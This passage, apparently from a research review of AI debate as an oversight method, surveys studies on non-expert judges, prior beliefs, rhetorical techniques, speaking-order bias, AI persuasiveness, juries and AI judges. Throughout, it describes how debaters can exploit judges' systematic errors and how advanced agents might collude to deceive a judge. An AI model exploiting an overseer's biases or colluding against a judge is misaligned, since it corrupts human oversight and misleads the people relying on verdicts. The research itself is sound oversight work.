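Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. To see how this could produce a gain, suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows 30 of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of about 47. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, they score 30 + 42 = 72, which beats both scores even though they found no flaw in anything the model wrote. Once a newer model also gets those 30 questions right, the combined score is no higher than the model's own.

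The evidence for this is indirect. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which they would also have got wrong more often. And on questions about long stories, which people didn't have time to read in full, conversation length made no difference. So the judges' own knowledge probably explains only part of the earlier success.

### When arguments for both answers helped

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on subjects where few people would know the answers: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. They told people that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions.

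In the first experiment, 192 online participants answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5, without using the internet. Half of them first read a one-turn debate, in which a model wrote one argument for each answer. Before getting any help, participants were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the debate were right 73% of the time. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and neither group was more accurate than the model.

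Seeing both arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who began at 50–50 would have moved to about 83% confidence in the model's answer without the arguments, but only to about 74% with them. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. A judge is most useful on those questions, because someone who defers to the model gets them all wrong. But Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. They found no significant effect in a related, preplanned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

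Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. As in the code debates, many of these successes depended on the model being inconsistent.

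In the second experiment, people had more time and an outside source. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without.

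Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. But a layperson who doesn't know what would contradict an answer about the law of evidence can easily search for 20 minutes without finding it.

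Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more. The top two got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The worst got 24, no better than guessing. Seeing the AI's answers may have made people's scores more similar by helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues had not assigned them at random.

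Freelancers with medical or legal experience did not score significantly higher. But this is weak evidence about expertise, because the analysis tested for an advantage across all four subjects, and a doctor's training would have helped with at most the surgery questions.

### What to do when the judge lacks expertise

Debate can still help a judge who lacks expertise. Carro and colleagues' non-expert judges improved after debates about science and technology, though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. People who need better verdicts can change the judge, the judge's tools or the question.

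Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. If the judge is good enough, the debaters learn to win by correcting the judge's mistakes; otherwise they learn to exploit those mistakes, and the verdicts get worse. They call this threshold only an intuition and say it could vary widely between questions. The condition at the start of this section suggests that it does, since the same person can settle a claim about subtraction but not one about surgery.

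Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", modeled on the superforecasters Philip Tetlock's research project identified, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate for a year or more. They stress that skill in judging arguments is different from knowledge of a subject, and might carry over to new subjects where that knowledge doesn't.

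It is unclear how to recognise such people. Recchia and colleagues gave the participants in their first experiment four reasoning tests. Numeracy predicted accuracy best, but accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. The code pilots are also discouraging, because the judges had experience with debates about stories but still didn't know how to check a claim about Python.

**Better tools.** A tool helps most when it turns a technical judgement into something the judge can look up. In the dispute about *f*, the judge could run the program. A reader of the New York University post suggested asking both models what to search for. The freelancers' experience shows that one model's suggestions can be poor. In a debate, though, the honest side would have a reason to suggest the search that exposes its opponent, but nobody seems to have tested this.

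Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a person accepts a single model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. This protects the person from a persuasive model, but somebody still has to find checks that a non-expert can carry out.

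Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. Whether malpractice caused an injury, for example, can depend on both medicine and law. Organisers could divide such a question and send each disputed claim to a specialist in the right field.

Specialists can help even when none of them knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that a cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart problem without knowing what the patient has. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialty. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis in that field is correct. If the specialist says no, that diagnosis is ruled out. When a model is wrong, it will name the ruled-out diagnosis one time in three, because there are three wrong answers. So if the model names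 it in 10% of cases, it must be wrong in about 30%, which makes its accuracy about 70%.

In general, with *K* options, if the model avoids the ruled-out option a fraction *q* of the time, its accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). In this example, that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. These partial answers are easier to collect than full answers from experts, but each gives less information, so the researchers would need almost four times as many to estimate the accuracy as precisely. The method doesn't use debate, and it measures a model's average accuracy without showing whether any particular answer is correct.

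After a question is divided into parts, someone has to combine the answers, which can also take expertise. Two specialists may each be right to say that their evidence points to cancer, but if both relied on the same faulty scan, their agreement means much less than it seems to. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate has no good way to combine evidence that shares a source of error.

**Using experts, or declining to answer.** An expert judge is the obvious remedy, but using one takes up the time that debate was supposed to save. Debate might still save time if the expert has to rule only on the last claim, not the whole question. When no expert is available, or experts can't settle the claim either, Irving and Askell advise giving up on that kind of question and keeping AI systems from pretending to answer it. Judges would then have to know the limits of their own competence, a skill they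 may also need to learn.

### The missing studies of expert judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had experts in medicine, law, science or software judge AI debates in their own field. The closest research comes from medicine, where physicians have used advice from a single AI system. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians diagnosed ten real patients who had had seizures or fainted, then assessed three kinds of AI-written argument about each case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice made a large difference. Physicians were 5 percentage points more accurate with a model's standard answer than with no advice, and 2.5 points more accurate with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Randomized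 Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared 53 participants who had AI feedback with 44 who did not. Three-quarters of the participants were kidney specialists.

None of these studies had a second agent arguing the other side, so they don't show whether an expert gains more from a debate than a layperson does. The most direct test would be to show the same debates to experts and laypeople and compare their verdicts on each kind of final claim. Recchia and colleagues think experts might be less prone than laypeople to become more confident in a wrong answer as they research it. But experts bring opinions to a debate, and in one experiment judges who described themselves as experts were no more resistant to rhetoric than the other judges.

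## How prior beliefs and rhetoric mislead judges

A judge who understands a debate can still pick the wrong winner. The judge may have believed the wrong answer from the start, may prefer the way one side presents its case, or may give too much weight to whoever speaks first or last. These errors do more damage in training if a debater can learn to cause them.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

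Suppose two judges each decide 70 out of 100 debates correctly. The first sometimes loses concentration, so the 30 mistakes are random. The true answer to any given question still wins about 70% of the time, so a model in training gets more reward for giving that answer. The mistakes only mean that training needs more debates.

The second judge never loses concentration but has a false belief about nutrition, and all 30 of its mistakes are on questions where that belief matters. The false answer wins every time on those questions, so the model learns to give it, and more training reinforces this. Readers can't tell the two judges apart if an experiment reports only accuracy.

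A debater can exploit a judge's error only if it controls what triggers the error. If organisers randomise the speaking order, a preference for the first speaker helps each side equally often and behaves like a random error. Debaters do control their wording, so they will learn any style that wins votes. In self-play both sides learn it, which cancels the advantage unless the style works better for false answers or distracts the judge from the evidence. The judge's beliefs are most useful to a debater that chooses its own answer, because it can pick the one the judge already believes. Models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments often did this when given a description of the judge.

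### What the judge already believes

Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find it more likely that the country paid for some research and gave up. Carro and colleagues built the questions for their 2026 experiments this way, with a false statement that fits a false general belief. About half of their judges held the false belief at the start. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in a separate group that heard a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower, so part of its gain may be due to chance.

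COVID-19 is a harder test than a topic like supersonic aircraft, about which few people feel strongly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* to study judges with firm opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to say whether specific claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles.

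In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false", while in the consultancies one copy argued alone. The models had reference sources to cite, and the judge could ask questions. Each session ran for three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes on average. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
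|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges seven percentage points more accurate. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may particularly benefit people with mainstream views, but the difference between the two groups comes from consultancy.

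When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about a pandemic also distrust a lone AI adviser.

Debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Among judges who began more than 70% confident, 13% of those with the right answer gave it up after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Of those who were confident and wrong, only a third corrected their answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though that difference could be chance. Judges who began less than 40% confident corrected 62% of their wrong answers after debates.

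The judges' confidence was a poor indicator of who was right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always reporting 50%.

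One limitation is that people with sceptical views about the pandemic in general started out almost as accurate on these claims as the other group, so the experiment is a weaker test of entrenched false beliefs than the topic suggests. In the final conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which adds claims about climate change, debate leads consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was probably nearer 4 on climate claims.

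Rahman and colleagues also asked whether an AI judge would do better if it imitated a person. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
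| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

They conclude that judges with personas could help to supervise advanced models. But it is unclear why the personas helped, because they did not make the model judge like the people it was imitating. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66% of cases with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree in about 61% of cases anyway. Giving a model beliefs can also backfire. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it.

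### How an argument is presented

Evidence mostly decided the debates in the COVID-19 experiment. The debaters often cited conflicting findings and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. Testing the effect of style requires debaters who try to win with it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many of the story's readers had thought guilty. Each side described the scene, made its case and then gave a rebuttal. The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

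The researchers wrote 68 debates about four stories. In 64 of them, one side used one of four techniques: tying everything back to the facts in its opening speech (anchoring), writing more, using fallacies, or using legal and forensic jargon. The culprit's accuser used the technique in half of these debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. The remaining four debates used none of these techniques.

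Overall, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 72 to 76 people judged each technique, and none had a statistically significant effect by itself.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
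| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The 8.6-point shift is an average across first and second speakers, so it doesn't show that any debater can gain that much by changing its style. In plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect, compared with 66.9% when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The estimated shift is half the gap between the last two figures. First speakers gained nothing from the techniques, so the whole shift appears to come from second speakers. Only 72 people judged plain debates, though, so this difference between speakers could be chance.

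The researchers also screened each manipulated debate with six AI judges. They kept the debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. Unscreened jargon would presumably sway people less. But a debater in training also tries many versions and keeps those that win, so the screened debates may be a fair guide to what training would produce.

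The longer speeches also differed in content as well as style. They contained an additional reason to believe the accusation, and a judge may sensibly give that reason some weight.

The experiment also left out debate's main defence against rhetoric, the opponent's rebuttal. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opponent's from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what a technical term added. In a live debate, it would have good reason to do both.

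The study also had no consultancy condition, in which people would have heard only the manipulated side. The same techniques might have moved them more than they did in the debate, or less. The study shows that style can still sway people who hear the other side's case. It doesn't show whether debate makes them more or less vulnerable than one-sided advice would, so the word "Compromised" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports.

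Judges named the culprit about half the time, no better than guessing, and they did no better in the plain debates than in the manipulated ones. This may be worse for debate than the shift itself. The innocent suspects were designed to be tempting choices, but the honest debater had equal access to the evidence and still could not reliably persuade the judges.

### Whether judges can protect themselves

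More confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side, and the 107 people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their science questions, where 61% of all human judges were right after a debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Discarding hesitant verdicts would therefore help on some kinds of question but not others, and a developer would have to find out which.

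Self-reported expertise did not help either. Liu and colleagues asked people about their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the technique in question. People who scored high on any of these were no more accurate. Those most familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those least familiar, although a gap like that could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons. People may overrate their own expertise, but qualified people can also be misled. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, lists experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, to the framing of a question, and to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers who researched an AI's wrong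 answers also tended to become more confident in them.

After giving a verdict, 30% of the judges of manipulated debates correctly identified the side that used manipulation. They had chosen that side less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%), but were no better at naming the culprit (52% against 51%). The honest debater used the technique in half the debates, so a judge who distrusts whoever sounds manipulative will reject the truth about as often as a lie. Judges may also have rejected a side first and then, when asked, called it biased. Almost half of the judges of debates without manipulation also reported bias.

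Attention to evidence looks more promising. In a story about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet point to the thief, but a colonel with large pockets could have hidden the necklace. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, however, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (12 of 19 against 31 of 41), so the benefit depends on where the decisive clue is. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to objections, as researchers have proposed for courtrooms.

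### Who speaks first or last

Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

A simpler explanation could be that some stories were easier to judge than others. The speaking order never changed within a story, so the honest side always opened in the same two stories and spoke second in the other two. If the two stories where it opened were easier, judges would have produced the same pattern without preferring either position. Telling these explanations apart would require running each story in both orders.

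In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the AI judge preferred the second speaker, so the direction of the order effect may depend on the judge or the format. Organisers can correct for it by having both debaters write each round simultaneously and then presenting the speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. They can't correct for it by giving the honest side the better slot, because they don't know which side is honest.

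Even better judges need their verdicts checked by swapping the order of the two sides. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers instead of debates. A small model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and stronger models changed 12% to 15%. An AI judge can read both versions afresh, but a person remembers the first reading, so a second person has to judge the swapped version.

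Debaters can't swap speaking order when their roles fix it. In proposer-critic debate, the critic has to speak after the proposer to have something to criticise. A judge who favours the last speaker will therefore favour the critic in every debate, and the model can learn from that bias.

### How persuasive debaters may become

GPT-4o is an old model, and the detective debaters followed a script. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested much stronger persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI models and people tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question in text chats lasting about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

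The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, but when they returned they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than it did. In the first two studies, none of the 275 people who tried to persuade others on these topics did better than the AI's average.

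The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

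The listeners heard no opposing AI, so these conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate. They also concerned opinions, so nobody can say how many people ended up with a wrong answer. An equally fast opponent could have challenged the false claims, but the judge would then face perhaps 74 claims in a quarter of an hour instead of 37, and the opponent would have to choose which to rebut. A word limit might help, since shorter messages removed the AI's lead over people. Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters 100 words per turn, but refuting a ten-word false claim may take the whole turn.

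### Whether a jury would correct the errors

As Carro and colleagues describe it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce that risk. If a debater can learn one judge's weaknesses, several judges with different weaknesses should be harder to fool.

Suppose one of three jurors is easily impressed by jargon, another by length, and the third holds a common false belief. A false argument full of jargon would win only the first juror's vote and lose. With a single judge, the same argument would win whenever that judge was the one impressed by jargon.

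The Condorcet jury theorem is the mathematics behind juries. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its original conditions: jurors choose between two options by majority vote, they are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent. Under these conditions, if each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time, a jury of seven 71%, and a jury of 25 about 85%.

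When jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding jurors makes the majority verdict less accurate. The detective stories show how this could happen, because judges found some much harder than others. The table shows how accurate independent juries would be on each story, calculated from the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts.

| Story | One judge | Jury of three | Jury of seven |
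|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% | 73% | 82% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% | 20% | 11% |

Going from one judge to a jury of seven raises average accuracy across the four stories only from about 55% to 59%, because the jury is right more often on the easy stories but wrong more often on the briefcase story. In training, a model that accused the wrong person in the briefcase story would win 71% of the time with a single judge and 89% with a jury of seven.

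Diversity helps only if it adds jurors who would not make the same mistake. A jury of judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19 might correct errors that come from either group's views, but not a misreading common to both. AI jurors can share even more of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* formed juries from copies of one model and estimated the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that the copies are always right or wrong together. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. By the standard formula, *n* jurors whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent jurors. At a correlation of 0.95, seven jurors are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones.

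Mixed juries in the same study also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues leave open whether jurors should deliberate, how to weigh their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues have since tried all three on small panels.

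A debater can also adapt to the jury. It could win all three votes in the example above with an argument that is long, full of jargon and appeals to a common belief. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a jury hold up against the worst claims a debater could come up with, which good average accuracy does not guarantee. A dishonest debater that can choose what to argue about will look for questions like the missing briefcase, where most people make the same mistake.

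## Whether AI models can replace the human judge

Human judging is slow and expensive. In experiments by Carro and colleagues (2026), people made 507 decisions and AI models made more than 75,000. At nine minutes each, the average in Khan and colleagues' study, people would have needed over 11,000 hours to make as many decisions as the models did. Training a model by debate probably requires decisions on at least that scale, so AI models would have to make most of them.

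### Three jobs for an AI judge

An AI judge can stand in for a person in an experiment. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges to save money and test more designs in a study that took about five million model calls. But the results carry over to people only if the model makes mistakes for reasons similar to people's. Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation, since nobody knows how well people would follow the arguments of an AI system far more capable than they are.

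A developer could also train a model to predict human verdicts. In 2018, Irving and colleagues planned for the judges to eventually be people or models trained from "sparse human judgements". They expected such a model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. A model that learns to predict human verdicts well will also learn people's systematic errors, such as a preference for longer speeches.

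The most ambitious proposal is for an older model to judge its successor. A model the developer trusts judges debates between copies of a somewhat stronger model. If that goes well, the stronger model judges the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Such a judge doesn't have to imitate people and may know far more than they do, so it could follow debates that no person could.

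### Who checks the judge

All of these proposals face the objection that a developer who used debate because it couldn't trust the debaters' answers now has to trust the AI judge's verdicts. If people check every verdict, the AI judge saves them no work.

Irving and colleagues suggest showing a sample of debates to both people and the model, and measuring how often their judgments agree. This takes little human effort and would expose a generally poor judge, but it is less useful for detecting a rare weakness. A model that agrees with people on 99% of sampled debates could be wrong on the other 1%, and training would reward a debater for steering towards such cases. Agreement with people is also the wrong standard on questions that people get wrong.

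Another reply is to give the judge a smaller job. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that in the formal theory of debate, the verifier is an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim. People still decide the disputed point, and the algorithm only works out which point to show them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) keeps the AI judge but has it rule on one claim that evidence could disprove, instead of scoring a whole answer, so that style has less influence on the verdict. A person could also check such a ruling more quickly.

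In a chain of judges, each model checks the next, and people need to check only the first. But the chain works only if every check succeeds. If there are four checks and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time. Smaller steps between models make each check more likely to succeed but require more checks, so Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps for each kind of task. They treat the checks as independent, but acknowledge that errors could compound. That seems likely to me, because when a judge wrongly approves a dishonest model, that model becomes the next judge.

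### How weak a judge can be

These replies matter only if debate helps an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this, on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

| Type of question | What the judge could see | Debate against consultancy | Debate against direct answering |
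|---|---|---|---|
| About an article | The question and checked quotations, but not the article | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Maths, logic, science and general knowledge | Everything the debaters could see | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for the weakest and strongest judges |
| About an image | Everything the debaters could see | Better | No clear difference |

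Kenton and colleagues think the weakest judge was too weak to learn much from a debate, and the strongest had little to learn from the debaters because it was the same model. The two judges in between are the best guide to scalable oversight, and they gained little or nothing from debate when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it.

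Results were more encouraging in open formats, where the model chooses which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the text-only questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the model when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. That is a reasonable trade-off for training, because approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

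Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judge models had too little training in judging. Developers train models to answer questions, and few of the training examples involve judging an argument. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because they then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. The researchers suggested training models specifically to judge debates.

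Engels and colleagues studied how a judge's accuracy changes with its own ability and that of the debaters. They measured general ability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters made almost no difference. On the fourth, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability mattered much. They consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge could stay effective against very persuasive debaters.

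Engels and colleagues estimate that debate's success rate falls towards 50% as the gap between judge and debaters widens, reaching 51.7% at 400 points. A judge who flips a coin scores 50%, so debate would add almost nothing at that gap. They also studied three other games, including one in which a model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. Success rates in those games were 9% to 14% at the same gap. Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is the best method, because someone playing at random almost never wins the other games.

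If more capable debaters are no harder to judge, the decline probably comes from the judge being weak in absolute terms. The estimates also depend on the trends continuing in a straight line and on the two debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### People and models on the same questions

Carro and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges directly, with much newer models. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Each question had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them over three rounds. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

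| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

The changes in accuracy after debate were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Two other small open models also became less accurate, but their declines were not statistically significant.

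Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but may not help weaker AI judges. People did gain the most in percentage points, but they started with 59% of their answers wrong, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash could not have gained 16 points even with a perfect score. The last column of the table shows that debate reduced GPT-5.2's wrong answers by a larger share than people's. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore fits Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models better than it fits GPT-5.2.

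All of the commercial models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate, but the table doesn't show that they are better judges of argument. They had probably read the relevant facts in training. A model that already knows the answer is useful, but it can give that answer without a debate. Debate is for questions where the judge doesn't know the answer, and these models rarely faced one.

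To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed the models to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true for half of the judges and false for the other half. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After debate, accuracy rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%). It barely changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

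These numbers look more like the human ones, but being told to believe something is different from believing it. The models also had instructions to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the results partly measure how each model balanced the two instructions. Among judges assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 had improved when it judged as itself, so the drop probably reflects how seriously it took the instruction to play a role, rather than an inability to follow the arguments.

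Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small models too far behind to follow it. They call this explanation tentative, and GPT-5.2 doesn't fit it, because GPT-5.2 improved despite being stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so presumably even closer to the debater.

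Consultancy made Claude Sonnet 4 significantly less accurate (from 84.4% to 76.6%), so a strong model arguing for something false may be more of a problem for this judge than debate itself. People didn't become more accurate after consultancy either, though they became more confident. With only about 80 or 90 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference between their accuracy after debate (57.6%) and after consultancy (48.8%). The number of people in the debate group who changed from a wrong answer to a right one is stronger evidence for debate.

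Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, but the gain was not statistically significant. If it held up, it would mean that a debate can correct a mistaken picture of a subject, not just a single answer.

### Panels of people and panels of models

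Carro and colleagues also grouped verdicts that people had already given individually into voting panels, to see whether several judges could correct one another.

| How people reached a verdict | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
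| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The two voting methods had the largest gains, and only those gains were statistically significant. But most of the 19-point rise came from the debate rather than the voting. The individuals whose data the researchers used to form the panels were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so a majority vote added only a point or two, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. The panels' gain looks larger partly because their accuracy before the debate was so low. Most people in one of the groups were wrong at that point, and voting lowers accuracy further when most voters are wrong.

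In the discussion groups, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy did not change. Someone who wants to use a panel of people can therefore skip the meeting and collect their votes.

The researchers again told the models on the AI panels what to believe. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half, so a panel that always followed its original majority would be right about half the time. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did little better, with a majority vote that was right 50.5% of the time before a debate and 53.8% after it. Seven copies reached 56.3%, but the difference between three and seven copies could be chance.

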